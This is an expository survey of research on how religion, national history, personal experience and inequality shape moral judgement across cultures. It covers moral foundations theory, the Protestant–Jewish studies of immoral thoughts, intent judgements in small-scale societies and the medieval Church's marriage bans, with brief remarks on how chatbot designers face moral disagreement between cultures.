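# How religion, national history and personal experience shape moral judgement, and how AI systems handle moral differences between cultures

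## How moral differences between religions and nations are measured

Moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, a thought or a character is right, wrong, good or bad. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long studied how these verdicts vary with religion, country and life history. The differences now have practical importance for engineers too, because people will disagree about what a chatbot or self-driving car used in many countries should do. Machine ethics is the study and design of how machines should act or advise when moral questions arise.

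Countries disagree far more on some moral questions than on others. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), a survey of 25 countries, 5% of adults in both Germany and Sweden called homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. There was more agreement about extramarital affairs, which a median of 77% across the same countries condemned, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Think Their Fellow Citizens Are ‘Morally Bad’*. Dolan's *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (2026) describes a similar mixture among students from 41 cultural groups. The students broadly agreed on whom to value most (family) and least (murderers), but only 21 of the groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

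Explaining such gaps is much harder than finding them, because Nigeria and Sweden differ not only in religion but also in wealth, law, schooling and nearly everything else social scientists measure.

### Religion, national history and personal experience

Religious affiliation is the religious group a person belongs to, however strong their belief, while religiosity is how strongly they believe in, practise and identify with a religion. In *Religion and Related Morality Across Cultures*, Saroglou (2019) separates both from a country's religious heritage, which may influence even citizens who never pray.

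Religion shapes moral judgement most obviously through doctrine. Saroglou thinks religion adds rules to morality rather than founding it, and supplies beliefs that guide how people apply widely shared values to particular cases. For example, nearly everyone objects to killing a person, and people who believe a fetus is a person extend that objection to abortion. Ritual and religious authority then help to maintain the rule. Doctrine may also affect whether people believe a mere thought can be wrong, which a five-country study of immoral thoughts examines.

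National history can shape moral judgement through law and schooling, which teach each generation what earlier ones permitted or punished. It can also do so through collective memory, the shared account of the past that a nation or group draws lessons from. Personal experience is narrower, covering only what someone has lived through, such as war, illness or poverty. It may change whom a person trusts or how real a danger seems, so two neighbours with the same church and the same schoolbooks can reach different moral judgements.

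The effects of religion, national history and personal experience are hard to separate in the data. Pew figures reported by OSV News show that 40% of Christians in Spain call abortion morally wrong, compared with 7% in Sweden. Within the United States, Religion Unplugged reports that 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics call homosexuality wrong. The gap between Spain and Sweden may reflect religious affiliation as well as nation, because Spain's Christians are mostly Catholic and Sweden's are mostly Lutheran.

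Orthodox Christians oppose homosexuality more than Catholics and Protestants do, although their theology is similar. Saroglou suggests two historical reasons, a sexually conservative communist past in Eastern Europe and long coexistence with Muslims around the Mediterranean. If this conjecture is right, part of the apparent effect of religion is due to history.

### Stories, statements, discussions and surveys

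A vignette is a short invented story that people are asked to judge. Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2024), in *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how wrong it is for a boy to leave a thumbtack on a classmate's chair, or for a teenage girl to ignore her parents' curfew. The method is appealing because everyone judges the same story, but the same words may not describe the same act everywhere, since breaking a curfew may be much more serious in one city than in another.

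In moral questionnaires, people rate general statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", instead of judging a story. In a focus group, a moderator leads a small group through a discussion and researchers analyse what they said. The discussion can reveal people's reasons, which ratings do not show, but the group is too small to estimate what share of a country agrees with them.

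Researchers use international surveys to measure what share of people hold a moral view. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, with an eighth wave planned for 2024–2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. UC San Diego's list of the survey's moral items includes tax cheating, bribe-taking, homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and wife-beating, which respondents rate from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Researchers also use the survey to compare populations with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from and produce text.

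### Shweder's three ethics and moral foundations theory

Researchers have to decide what counts as moral before they can measure it. For decades the leading answer came from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as progress from fear of punishment, through social convention, to general principles of rights and justice. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, object that this limits morality to the values that Westerners favour.

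*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, describes one of the anthropologist Richard Shweder's examples from India. Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because of rules about "death pollution". The rule against cutting hair fits poorly into Kohlberg's scheme because a haircut harms nobody and infringes no one's rights. Shweder proposed three ethics: autonomy, which protects individuals, their rights and their freedom; community, which protects the group, with its roles and duties; and divinity, which protects the soul and whatever people hold sacred. People can reach the same verdict from any of the three. A person might oppose assisted suicide because the patient could come to harm, because it breaks a duty to the family, or because life belongs to God. A survey that records only the verdict cannot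 distinguish between these reasons.

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph developed the idea further in moral foundations theory. Atari and Haidt set out the theory's four claims in the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*: evolution has given humans a "first draft" of morality; culture edits the draft as a child grows up; intuition comes before reasoning, which often justifies it afterwards; and there are several foundations because social life posed several recurring problems. The theory began with five foundations and now has six: care for those who suffer, equality of shares, proportionality between effort and reward, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers chastity and the sacredness of the body.

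The sixth came with a revised questionnaire, which Atari and colleagues published in 2023. They gave a pool of 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each, kept the 36 that worked best, and averaged each person's ratings into a score from 1 to 5 for every foundation. Five of the nations give a sense of the spread:

| Nation | Care | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
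| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.63 |

Excluding Japan, national averages in the 19-nation study span about three quarters of a point for care and 1.7 points for purity. Religious groups also differ most on purity. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and affiliation statistically accounted for 46% of the variance in purity scores, compared with 8% for care. If the scores measure what they appear to measure, religious and secular people differ modestly over suffering and greatly over chastity and the sacred.

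### Why comparisons mislead

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. The weakest form requires only that the statements cluster into the same moral foundations everywhere. Comparing averages also requires that two people who care equally about purity, for example, give each purity statement the same rating, whichever country they live in. Atari and colleagues checked what share of the statements' baseline ratings shifted between countries, with 25% as the acceptable limit. Loyalty was just within the limit at 24.6%, but purity exceeded it at 39.5%. The largest problem was a statement comparing the human body to a temple, which one reader might take as theology and another as advice about diet.

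Purity therefore has both the largest religious differences and the least trustworthy averages. I don't expect the failure to account for the whole 1.5-point gap between Muslims and the non-religious, since most of the problem came from Argentina and Chile, but small differences in purity mean little.

Other tests are more favorable to the theory. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the older five-foundation structure holds up across 30 societies, and Wild et al. (2025) found the six newer foundations robust in their own analyses. But a stable structure meets only the weaker requirement and is not enough by itself to justify ranking countries.

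Invariance tests can miss differences in how people use a rating scale. Japanese respondents, for example, scored lowest of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity. They may care less about those foundations, or they may avoid the top of the scale. If such a habit lowers every rating by the same amount, its effect is indistinguishable from a real difference in the average.

Confounders, which are third factors such as wealth or education, could also produce an apparent effect of religion or nation. In the 19-nation study, roughly 760 of the 909 Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Comparing Muslims with Christians is therefore very nearly the same as comparing four Arab countries with the rest of the sample, and the simple averages cannot separate the effect of religion from that of country.

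Differences in wealth can also distort these comparisons. *The Global God Divide* (Salazar, 2020) reports that a median of 45% of people across 34 countries think belief in God is necessary for morality, and that this share varies with economic development. Adjusting for wealth can change how religions rank. Buddhists often appear about as tolerant of homosexuality as non-believers, but Saroglou cites an analysis that found them more opposed than Christians after adjusting for national and household wealth.

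Student samples are cheap and convenient, but they distort results in a way that is hard to correct. Dolan describes a ranking that placed forests above foreigners, and it came from students. Their grandparents might well have ordered the list differently. In a country where few people reach university, students may also resemble students abroad more than their compatriots.

A national average may not describe a typical citizen. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, gives Americans' answers from 2017 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The unweighted mean is about 6.5, but only about 8% of respondents chose 6 or 7, while 35% chose 10 and 17% chose 1. Differences within a country can also be much larger than those between countries. In the vignette study by Kirkland and colleagues, only about 13% of the variance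 in moral judgements lay between countries.

### Economic inequality as a rival explanation

That vignette study also offers an explanation for national differences that does not rely on doctrine or collective memory. Kirkland and colleagues argue that a wide gap between rich and poor makes people feel that society is breaking down, a perception sociologists call anomie, and that people then judge others harshly to try to restore order.

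To test this, they asked 6,665 students at 41 universities to judge 24 vignettes, and compared the verdicts with each country's Gini index, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete inequality). Students in more unequal countries judged more harshly. When inequality was one standard deviation higher, verdicts were about 0.20 of a standard deviation harsher, after controlling for religiosity, national wealth, politics, age, gender and social status. Within countries, students who perceived more inequality were only very slightly harsher (0.04).

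A companion study of American cities found that a rise of 0.1 in the Gini index was associated with 6.5% more moral words on Twitter, and that inequality in one year predicted moral language in the next. This order suggests that inequality may increase moral language, but the study calls for experiments before anyone draws a causal conclusion. Counting moral words also doesn't measure harsh judgement, since the count includes words such as "respect". The evidence that anomie explains the link is weaker still, because the effects were small and only marginally significant.

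The study does not rule out an influence of religion either, since the importance of religion to a student was separately associated with harsher judgement (0.12). It also did not control for a country's religious heritage or institutional history. Much of Latin America is unequal, historically Catholic and formerly colonial, and the effects of these factors are hard to separate with only 41 samples. The finding is a reason to check how much of a national difference inequality could explain before attributing it to religion or history.

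### Disagreement is not relativism

Even if researchers solved all these problems and knew exactly how Nigerians and Germans judge homosexuality, and why, they would still not know who is right. Researchers can observe that people judge differently, but moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint, is a philosophical thesis. So is the related claim that no judgement is better than another.

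The fact that people disagree about morality implies that morality is relative only if we add a premise, such as that people would have agreed by now if there were a correct answer. Critics reply that people disagreed for centuries about the causes of disease without making those causes relative. A relativist can answer that ethics lacks medicine's agreed ways of checking claims. This is a serious point, but it is about the nature of ethics, so it can't be settled by a survey. Some moral disagreement also rests on other beliefs. For example, two people who both condemn killing may differ only over whether a fetus is a person.

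A chatbot with one fixed view of homosexuality will contradict the majority in either Lagos or Berlin. Its designers could make it follow the local majority instead, but deferring to majorities is itself a moral choice, and a member of a local minority may have good reason to reject it. Errors in measuring moral views also carry over into a chatbot's design. If designers tuned a chatbot to the American average of 6.5, it would take a position that about one in twelve American respondents chose.

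## How religious groups judge immoral thoughts and intentions

Researchers can test whether doctrine affects moral judgement by choosing a point on which two religions' teachings differ and comparing how their members judge an everyday case. The psychologists Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin used this method in *Religion and the Morality of Mentality* (2001) to study whether American Protestants and Jews differ in how they judge immoral thoughts that nobody acts on.

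### Protestant and Jewish teaching about thoughts

In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus teaches that a man who looks at a woman with lust has already committed adultery in his heart. Jimmy Carter, a Protestant, admitted to this sin in a *Playboy* interview, which gave Cohen and Rozin their idea. According to *Morality of Mentality and Culture* (Wormley, Moon and colleagues, 2025), Protestants emphasise faith, inner character and the condition of the soul, while Jewish teaching measures character mainly by action. Judaism also teaches that people have two natural inclinations, one good (*yetzer tov*) and one evil (*yetzer ra*), and that a person who resists the evil one may earn merit. For example, a daughter who finds it hard to respect her parents but does so anyway may deserve more credit than one who finds it easy.

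Ordinary believers seem to have absorbed some of their religion's teaching on this. In a survey reported in *Faith versus practice* (Cohen, Siegel and Rozin, 2003), Jews and Protestants gave practice equal importance in being religious, but Protestants gave belief more importance than Jews did.

Cohen and Rozin asked American students to judge Mr. B, a married man. An attractive colleague flirts with him, both of them know she would be willing to have an affair, and he sometimes consciously entertains the idea, but the story mentions no affair. Protestants judged Mr. B more harshly than Jews did, by 0.71 standard deviations (*d* = 0.71). They were also harsher on people who privately disliked their parents or thought about harming a professor's dog in revenge. The two groups agreed in condemning immoral behaviour.

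In the 2001 data, the gap between Protestants' and Jews' moral judgements of thoughts mostly disappeared only when Cohen and Rozin adjusted for the basic belief that thoughts matter morally as much as actions. Protestants also expect immoral thoughts to lead to action more than Jews do, according to Cohen (2003), in *Religion, Likelihood of Action, and the Morality of Mentality*, but this expectation doesn't fully explain the difference in moral judgement. Cohen, Malka and colleagues (2006), in *Religion and unforgivable offenses*, found Jews more likely than Protestants to say that certain offences are unforgivable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Jews are more lenient in general.

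The evidence was still thin. Each comparison included between 98 and 196 American students. The Jewish students, as a small minority in a mostly Christian country, might have absorbed some Christian attitudes or exaggerated their differences from the majority. Cohen and Rozin had also collected answers from Catholics, but left them out to keep the findings clear-cut.

### The replication in five countries

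Wormley and colleagues, a team that includes Cohen, repeated the Mr. B study as a registered report. In this format, reviewers examine the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before anyone collects data, which makes it harder to present a result found afterwards as the original prediction. The team recruited Protestants, Jews, Catholics and non-religious people in the United States, and one group in each of four other countries, 833 people in total.

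Respondents answered five questions about Mr. B, such as how sinful or virtuous his thoughts are. Each person's answers gave an impression score, where zero is the average of the whole sample and higher numbers are more favourable. Respondents then rated the statement "Immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Group | People | Impression of Mr. B | Agreement that thoughts are as bad as actions |
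|---|---|---|---|
| American Jews | 94 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Israeli Jews | 106 | 0.26 | 2.63 |
| American Protestants | 91 | −0.16 | 3.16 |
| Brazilian Protestants | 160 | −0.33 | 4.07 |
| American Catholics | 87 | −0.09 | 2.62 |
| Irish Catholics | 89 | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| Non-religious Americans | 68 | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Non-religious Chinese | 138 | −0.18 | 2.75 |

The American result held up well. Jews thought better of Mr. B than Protestants did (*d* = 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.95). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American Jew would have a more favourable impression than a randomly chosen American Protestant about 68 times in 100, so the difference is substantial but the groups overlap a lot. The abstract's claim that American Protestants consider immoral thoughts as bad as actions is a little strong for an average of 3.16, barely past the midpoint.

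American Catholics' impressions of Mr. B were close to those of Protestants, although Catholics agreed less with the general statement. Wormley and colleagues had predicted that Catholics would resemble Jews, because Catholicism also emphasises tradition and ritual. Non-religious Americans gave almost the same responses as Jews on both measures. This counts against the idea that secular people in a historically Protestant country inherit a Protestant habit of condemning thoughts.

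Comparing people of the same religion across countries gives different results for the two measures. Israeli and American Jews had nearly identical impressions of Mr. B, and Brazilian Protestants were only slightly harsher than American ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Irish Catholics viewed him more favourably than American Catholics did (*d* = 0.52), and non-religious Chinese viewed him less favourably than non-religious Americans did (*d* = 0.66). After Wormley and colleagues controlled for sex, education and religiosity, only the Catholic difference remained.

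Agreement with the general statement differed more clearly by country. Israeli Jews agreed with it more than American Jews (*d* = 0.64), Brazilian Protestants more than American Protestants (*d* = 0.78), and non-religious Chinese more than non-religious Americans (*d* = 0.86). All three differences remained after the same controls. Catholics were again the exception, this time because Irish and American Catholics agreed with it about equally.

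### Does the belief about thoughts explain the verdict on Mr. B?

Cohen and Rozin thought Protestants judge Mr. B harshly because they believe thoughts matter as much as actions. Wormley and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is statistically accounted for by a measured belief.

American Protestants scored 1.26 points higher than American Jews on the statement about thoughts (3.16 versus 1.90). Among people of the same religion, each extra point of agreement went with an impression of Mr. B about 0.34 points lower. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, −0.43. This is how much lower the Protestants' impression should be if the groups differed only in this belief. The remaining difference, called the direct effect, is −0.06. The two effects add up to −0.49, which matches the gap between the groups in the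 table apart from rounding.

The belief therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap. A Protestant and a Jew who agreed with the statement equally strongly would differ by only about 0.06 in their impression of Mr. B. The confidence interval for this remaining difference runs from −0.26 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one about half the size of the original gap.

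Wormley and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn a view of thoughts from their religion and country, and that this view then shapes their moral judgement. They acknowledge that the figures can't establish this. Nobody can assign people to religions at random, so some other difference between American Jews and Protestants may influence both their view of thoughts and their moral judgement.

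The causal order is also uncertain because respondents judged Mr. B before rating the statement. Someone who had just called his thoughts sinful might agree, for consistency, that thoughts are as bad as actions. The analysis would still produce −0.43, since it uses only the associations between the answers. Even if the belief does come first, it is close to a general version of the verdict it is supposed to explain. Wormley and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help by changing how much importance people attach to the belief and then measuring whether their opinion of an offender changes.

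The belief explains less across countries than within the United States. In the supplement to the preprint by Wormley and colleagues, Israeli Jews scored about 0.72 higher than American Jews on the statement. That should have made their impression of Mr. B about 0.22 lower, but it was only 0.06 lower, so something else must have made them judge him less harshly. Non-religious Chinese were 0.50 below American Jews, and the belief accounted for only about half of the gap. Irish and American Catholics held nearly the same view of thoughts but judged Mr. B differently.

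### Why people of the same religion might differ

Americans may judge immoral thoughts mildly because individualism and respect for free speech make private thoughts seem nobody else's business. Minority status may also matter. American Jews may reject the statement more firmly than Israeli Jews to distinguish themselves from the Protestant majority. Wormley and colleagues included Israel partly because of this possibility. Religiosity is a less likely explanation, since the two Jewish samples were about equally religious, and not very religious on average.

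The Brazilian and American samples may contain different kinds of Protestants. The Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal movement, is far more common in Brazil. In China, many people who say they have no religion worship local deities or ancestors, and Confucian writers long taught that the "bandits in the mind" are harder to suppress than the bandits in the mountains. Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist traditions also hold that gods can know a person's thoughts. These conjectures are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

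In an exploratory analysis, people who scored higher on collectivism agreed more that thoughts are as bad as actions (a correlation of 0.35). This goes against Cohen's earlier theory that condemning thoughts is an individualist tendency. Perhaps people who prize family bonds want to guard against even imagined betrayals of them.

Recruitment may account for some of the differences between countries. The American and Irish respondents came from Prolific, an online research platform, while the Chinese respondents came through social workers' community networks. About two-thirds of the Chinese respondents had no more than a high-school education, compared with about 6% of the non-religious Americans. Statistical controls for education are not very reliable when two groups overlap so little.

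Wormley and colleagues also report the main American result inconsistently. They first say that the gap between Jews and Protestants remains after controlling for sex, education and religiosity. After comparing all four American groups, they say that only the gap between Jews and Catholics remains, and they don't reconcile the two statements. The controls matter because the Protestants were considerably more religious than the Jews. It is also unclear what controlling for religiosity achieves, because Cohen, Siegel and Rozin found that Jews' ratings of their own religiosity depended on how much they practised and not on what they believed. A Jew and a Protestant with the same score may be religious in quite different ways.

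The impression score, like every other multi-question scale in the study, failed the test of measurement invariance, so differences between the averages may partly reflect how each group understood the questions. The statement about thoughts is a single item, so researchers can't test it this way. Everyone also read about the same sexual temptation just before rating that statement. Cohen and Rozin's other stories suggest that the American difference extends beyond sex, but nobody in Israel, Ireland, Brazil or China was asked to judge the person plotting against the professor's dog.

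### Intention in ten societies

Mr. B does nothing, but people more often have to judge someone who has already acted. The person's state of mind then matters because it separates a crime from an accident. Western law and psychology treat intention as central, and Kupfer et al. (2026) conclude in *Mental states* that people rely on mental states especially when they judge how wrong an act is. However, most of the evidence comes from industrialised countries.

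Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers and Himba herders in Africa, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, and residents of Los Angeles. Participants heard stories about a theft, a blow, a poisoned well and a broken food taboo. In one version of the theft, a man takes someone's bag on purpose, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Other versions didn't state his intention but gave him a motive to take it or a motive not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and how the act would affect his reputation.

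On average across the ten societies, intent (or a motive) multiplied the odds of a more severe judgement by five. If an accidental act had an even chance of being rated at least "bad", the deliberate version would have about a five-in-six chance. The effect varied widely between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine, while Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa.

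The effect of intent also depended on the kind of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by about 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect could be due to chance. Someone who eats forbidden food by mistake has still broken the taboo. Societies disagreed most about the importance of intent in theft, and hardly at all about its importance in the food taboo.

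The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the answers are comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, published by Cognition and Culture, he points out that Yasawans judged every act equally mildly, and suggests they may have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale each time. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and villagers there consider stealing from a tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from a neighbour. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation could account for some, much or even all of the variation, but that systematic data were worth having before anyone could explain them. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but Barrett also concedes that the study may have measured how people understood the stories as well as how they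 judge.

### Two communities in Fiji

Yasawans may have had another reason for disregarding intention. In parts of the Pacific, people believe that nobody can know what another person is thinking, or that it is improper to speculate about it. Anthropologists call this a norm of mental opacity. It makes sense for people who believe intentions are unknowable to judge an act by its results.

McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, tested this by comparing indigenous iTaukei Fijians from Yasawa, who have such a norm, with Indo-Fijians, who do not, and with North Americans. Willard explains in Medical Xpress' *An accident?* (2019) that comparing two groups in Fiji helps rule out the country's government or legal system as the cause. Participants judged deliberate harms, accidents and failed attempts. The iTaukei gave more weight to outcomes than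 the other groups did and judged accidental harms more severely.

The researchers also prompted some participants to focus on a character's thoughts and others on the character's actions. The prompt about thoughts influenced iTaukei participants most, perhaps because they do not normally consider thoughts when judging. This result also makes it less likely that their answers came from a habit of giving the same response to everything.

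The Fijian comparison suggests that Christian teaching alone is not enough to make people focus on intention. Most iTaukei are Christians and most Indo-Fijians are Hindus or Muslims, yet the iTaukei cared less about intention. When researchers asked how God would judge such cases, the iTaukei expected God to emphasise outcomes, while Indo-Fijians and North Americans expected God to emphasise intent. Among the iTaukei, local ideas about the mind seem to have influenced Christianity at least as much as Christianity influenced those ideas.

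Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. In further stories from the ten-society study, a man struck someone in self-defence, or to get past and put out a fire, and people in every society accepted at least some such reasons as an excuse. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe villagers in Madagascar who believe that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. But the same villagers readily distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose.

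Barrett and Saxe also cite the ten-society study, in which societies differed about twice as much in how they judged each story as in how much they weighed intent overall. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the larger figure measures how bad each society considers theft or poisoning, whatever the intention. The weight given to intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between stories (0.25). I therefore think that situations matter everywhere and that societies still differ in how readily they excuse a mistake.

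Family structure may help explain those differences. Barrett and Saxe report that Curtin and colleagues reanalysed the ten-society data and found that people in societies with tighter kinship ties excused accidents and mistakes less.

### Believers and disbelievers in the United States and Sweden

Comparisons between religions don't show what difference believing in God makes. Many people suspect that atheists lack a moral compass, and Ståhl (2021) examined this suspicion in *The amoral atheist?* using four surveys. The first two covered 429 people in the United States, and the other two covered 4,193 people in the United States and Sweden. Surveying both countries allowed Ståhl to check whether disbelief goes with the same values in the United States, where it is unusual, as in Sweden, where it is common.

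Ståhl used the older, five-foundation version of moral foundations theory and sorted the foundations into two sets. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the "binding foundations" of loyalty, authority and purity hold a group together. Disbelievers endorsed the binding foundations considerably less than believers did in both countries. In the first of the large surveys, disbelief accounted for 12.5% of the variance in binding values (9.7% after controlling for political views) and less than 1% of the variance in care and fairness. In the small American studies, less religious people reported being no more willing than others to behave unethically to get ahead.

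Disbelievers were somewhat more likely to judge acts such as torture, treason or abortion by whether the good consequences outweigh the bad, instead of ruling them out entirely, a difference that accounted for 3.5% of the variance. Wormley and colleagues found no sign that these utilitarian attitudes explained the differences between their groups, including non-religious Americans' leniency towards Mr. B, whose thoughts have no visible consequences. Non-religious Chinese judged him about as harshly as American Protestants did.

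Ståhl doubts that disbelief itself changes people's values, and looked instead at what causes disbelief. One possible cause is what a person saw while growing up. Children are more likely to believe when the adults around them attend services, perform demanding rituals or make sacrifices for their faith, because these efforts would be wasted if the beliefs were false. Ståhl asked respondents how common this behaviour had been in their community, and how dangerous they considered the world. After Ståhl accounted for both answers, the share of variance in binding values explained by disbelief fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

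The same answers help to explain why Americans endorsed binding values more than Swedes. In a mediation analysis of the first large survey, exposure to religious behaviour in childhood accounted for about 72% of that gap. The caution about Mr. B applies here as well, since Ståhl measured everything at one time and relied on adults' memories of childhood. Someone who has left a religion may remember a less devout community than a sibling who stayed. The surveys also excluded people who didn't know whether God exists. In the first large survey, excluding them and those who skipped the question removed 27% of the original sample, so the comparison is between people with settled answers.

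## The medieval Church's marriage rules and present-day morality

A religion can influence even people who reject its teachings, if it once changed the families and institutions they grew up in. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It proposes that the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church, weakened Europe's extended families in the Middle Ages by banning marriage between relatives. In this account, populations that lived under these rules for centuries then became more individualistic and more impartial towards strangers.

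### From cousin marriage to impartiality

Schulz says in Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that before the Church's marriage bans, European kinship did not differ much from kinship elsewhere. Most populations had clans or similar kin groups, cousin marriage, men with several wives, and property that relatives owned jointly.

The Church first banned marriages that families used to maintain alliances, such as a widow's marriage to her dead husband's brother. It later forbade marriage to distant cousins, in-laws, step-relatives and spiritual kin such as godparents. Early in the second millennium, the ban reached sixth cousins. The Church also promoted marriage by choice, often required newlyweds to set up their own household, and ended legal adoption, remarriage and concubinage. Without these ways to get a legitimate heir, many lineages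 died out. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small households with weak ties to wider kin.

People who depend on a clan for work, protection and a spouse do well by being loyal, obeying their elders and favouring relatives. People with few relatives to rely on have to cooperate with strangers, which is easier if everyone follows the same rules. Schulz and colleagues think children adapt to whichever kind of society they grow up in, and that parents keep passing on the resulting attitudes long after the clans have gone.

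The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of the same prohibitions but never the broad ban on cousin marriage, and it enforced its rules less vigorously. If the marriage rules mattered, rather than Christianity in general, centuries under the Eastern Church should have had a weaker effect.

### How the study measures the past

Schulz and colleagues measure Church exposure by how long a population lived under the medieval Church. For countries, they adjust this measure for migration since 1500, so they count the exposure of European Americans' ancestors in the figure for the United States. For 440 regions within Europe, they date exposure by the spread of bishoprics between 550 and 1500.

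Kinship intensity is the strength of a society's extended family institutions. The team's index averages five features: a preference for cousin marriage, marriage of one man to several women, several generations living together, descent traced through only one parent's side, and clans or marriages confined to one locality. The data come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of anthropologists' descriptions of more than a thousand societies. On average, the descriptions refer to around 1900. The team also collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. They estimated the rates for Italy, Spain and France from requests to the pope for permission to marry a cousin.

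Longer exposure to the Western Church is associated with weaker kinship, as it should be if the argument is right. Each additional 500 years is associated with kinship intensity that is 1.2 standard deviations lower and a cousin marriage rate that is 91% lower.

### Lying for a friend, and other comparisons between countries

The study uses 24 psychological and behavioural measures, but many, such as creativity, have little to do with morality. The closest to a moral judgement is the passenger's dilemma, in which respondents say whether they would endorse lying in court to help a friend whose reckless driving has killed a pedestrian. In another test of impartiality, students roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting certain numbers, so an excess of high-paying reports reveals dishonesty. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

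| Measure | Countries with data | Western Church exposure | Eastern Church exposure | Cousin marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in court for a friend | 43 | −0.69 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| High-paying claims in the die game | 23 | −0.69 | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York | 149 | −0.47 | −0.37 | 0.33 |
| Voluntary blood donations | 169 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.57 |
| Trust in outsiders relative to family and neighbours | 77 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.51 |

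People in countries with long exposure to the Western Church are less willing to lie for the friend, but exposure to the Eastern Church makes almost no difference. The kinship index predicts the answers poorly (0.26, which could be due to chance), perhaps because most of the countries with data are European and have similar scores.

Someone who lies for a friend does not necessarily care less about morality, since loyalty is also a moral value. Jonathan Beauchamp, who co-wrote the study, says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that weaker kinship is not "better", because close families also provide a financial safety net.

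These comparisons may be heavily confounded. Countries with long exposure to the Western Church also tend to be rich and have effective courts, and people may be more willing to tell the truth in a court they trust.

### European regions and the children of immigrants

Comparing people within one country removes differences in national wealth and law. Schulz and colleagues therefore linked Church exposure in the 440 regions to the answers of more than 200,000 Europeans. Within countries, people from regions with longer exposure were more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting, and more often expected others to treat them fairly. Adjusting for religiosity and denomination did not weaken these results, which suggests today's religious beliefs do not explain them. The results also held in the 191 regions of formerly socialist countries.

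An additional thousand years under the Church is associated with a change of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, though the study calls these effects large. For trust, a change of that size would move an average person to roughly the 55th percentile.

Within Italy, fewer than 30% of households used cheques in the provinces with the most cousin marriage, compared with more than 60% where it was almost absent. A doubling of the cousin-marriage rate was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. The link with blood donation remained after researchers adjusted for schooling and the old borders of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it is not just a contrast between north and south.

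The most informative comparison is among roughly 14,000 adults born in Europe to immigrant mothers. They grew up under the same laws as their neighbours, so differences linked to the mother's country must have come through families or communities. An extra thousand years of Western Church exposure in the mother's country was associated with differences of 16% to 29% of a standard deviation in individualism, conformity, trust and expected fairness. When researchers compared about 3,000 people whose families came from the same country but different ethnic groups, those from groups with more intensive kinship were again more conformist and less individualistic. The results for trust and fairness were less certain.

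One result in the immigrant data fits the argument badly. Exposure to the Eastern Church predicted individualism and non-conformity at least as strongly as exposure to the Western Church did, although the Eastern Church had the weaker marriage rules. Eastern Church exposure did not predict expected fairness.

Neither the regional nor the immigrant data include the passenger's dilemma. Trusting strangers and expecting fair treatment are beliefs about how other people behave, and someone can hold strict universal principles while expecting to be cheated. Most of the evidence about moral judgement itself therefore comes from comparing countries, which is the comparison most vulnerable to confounding.

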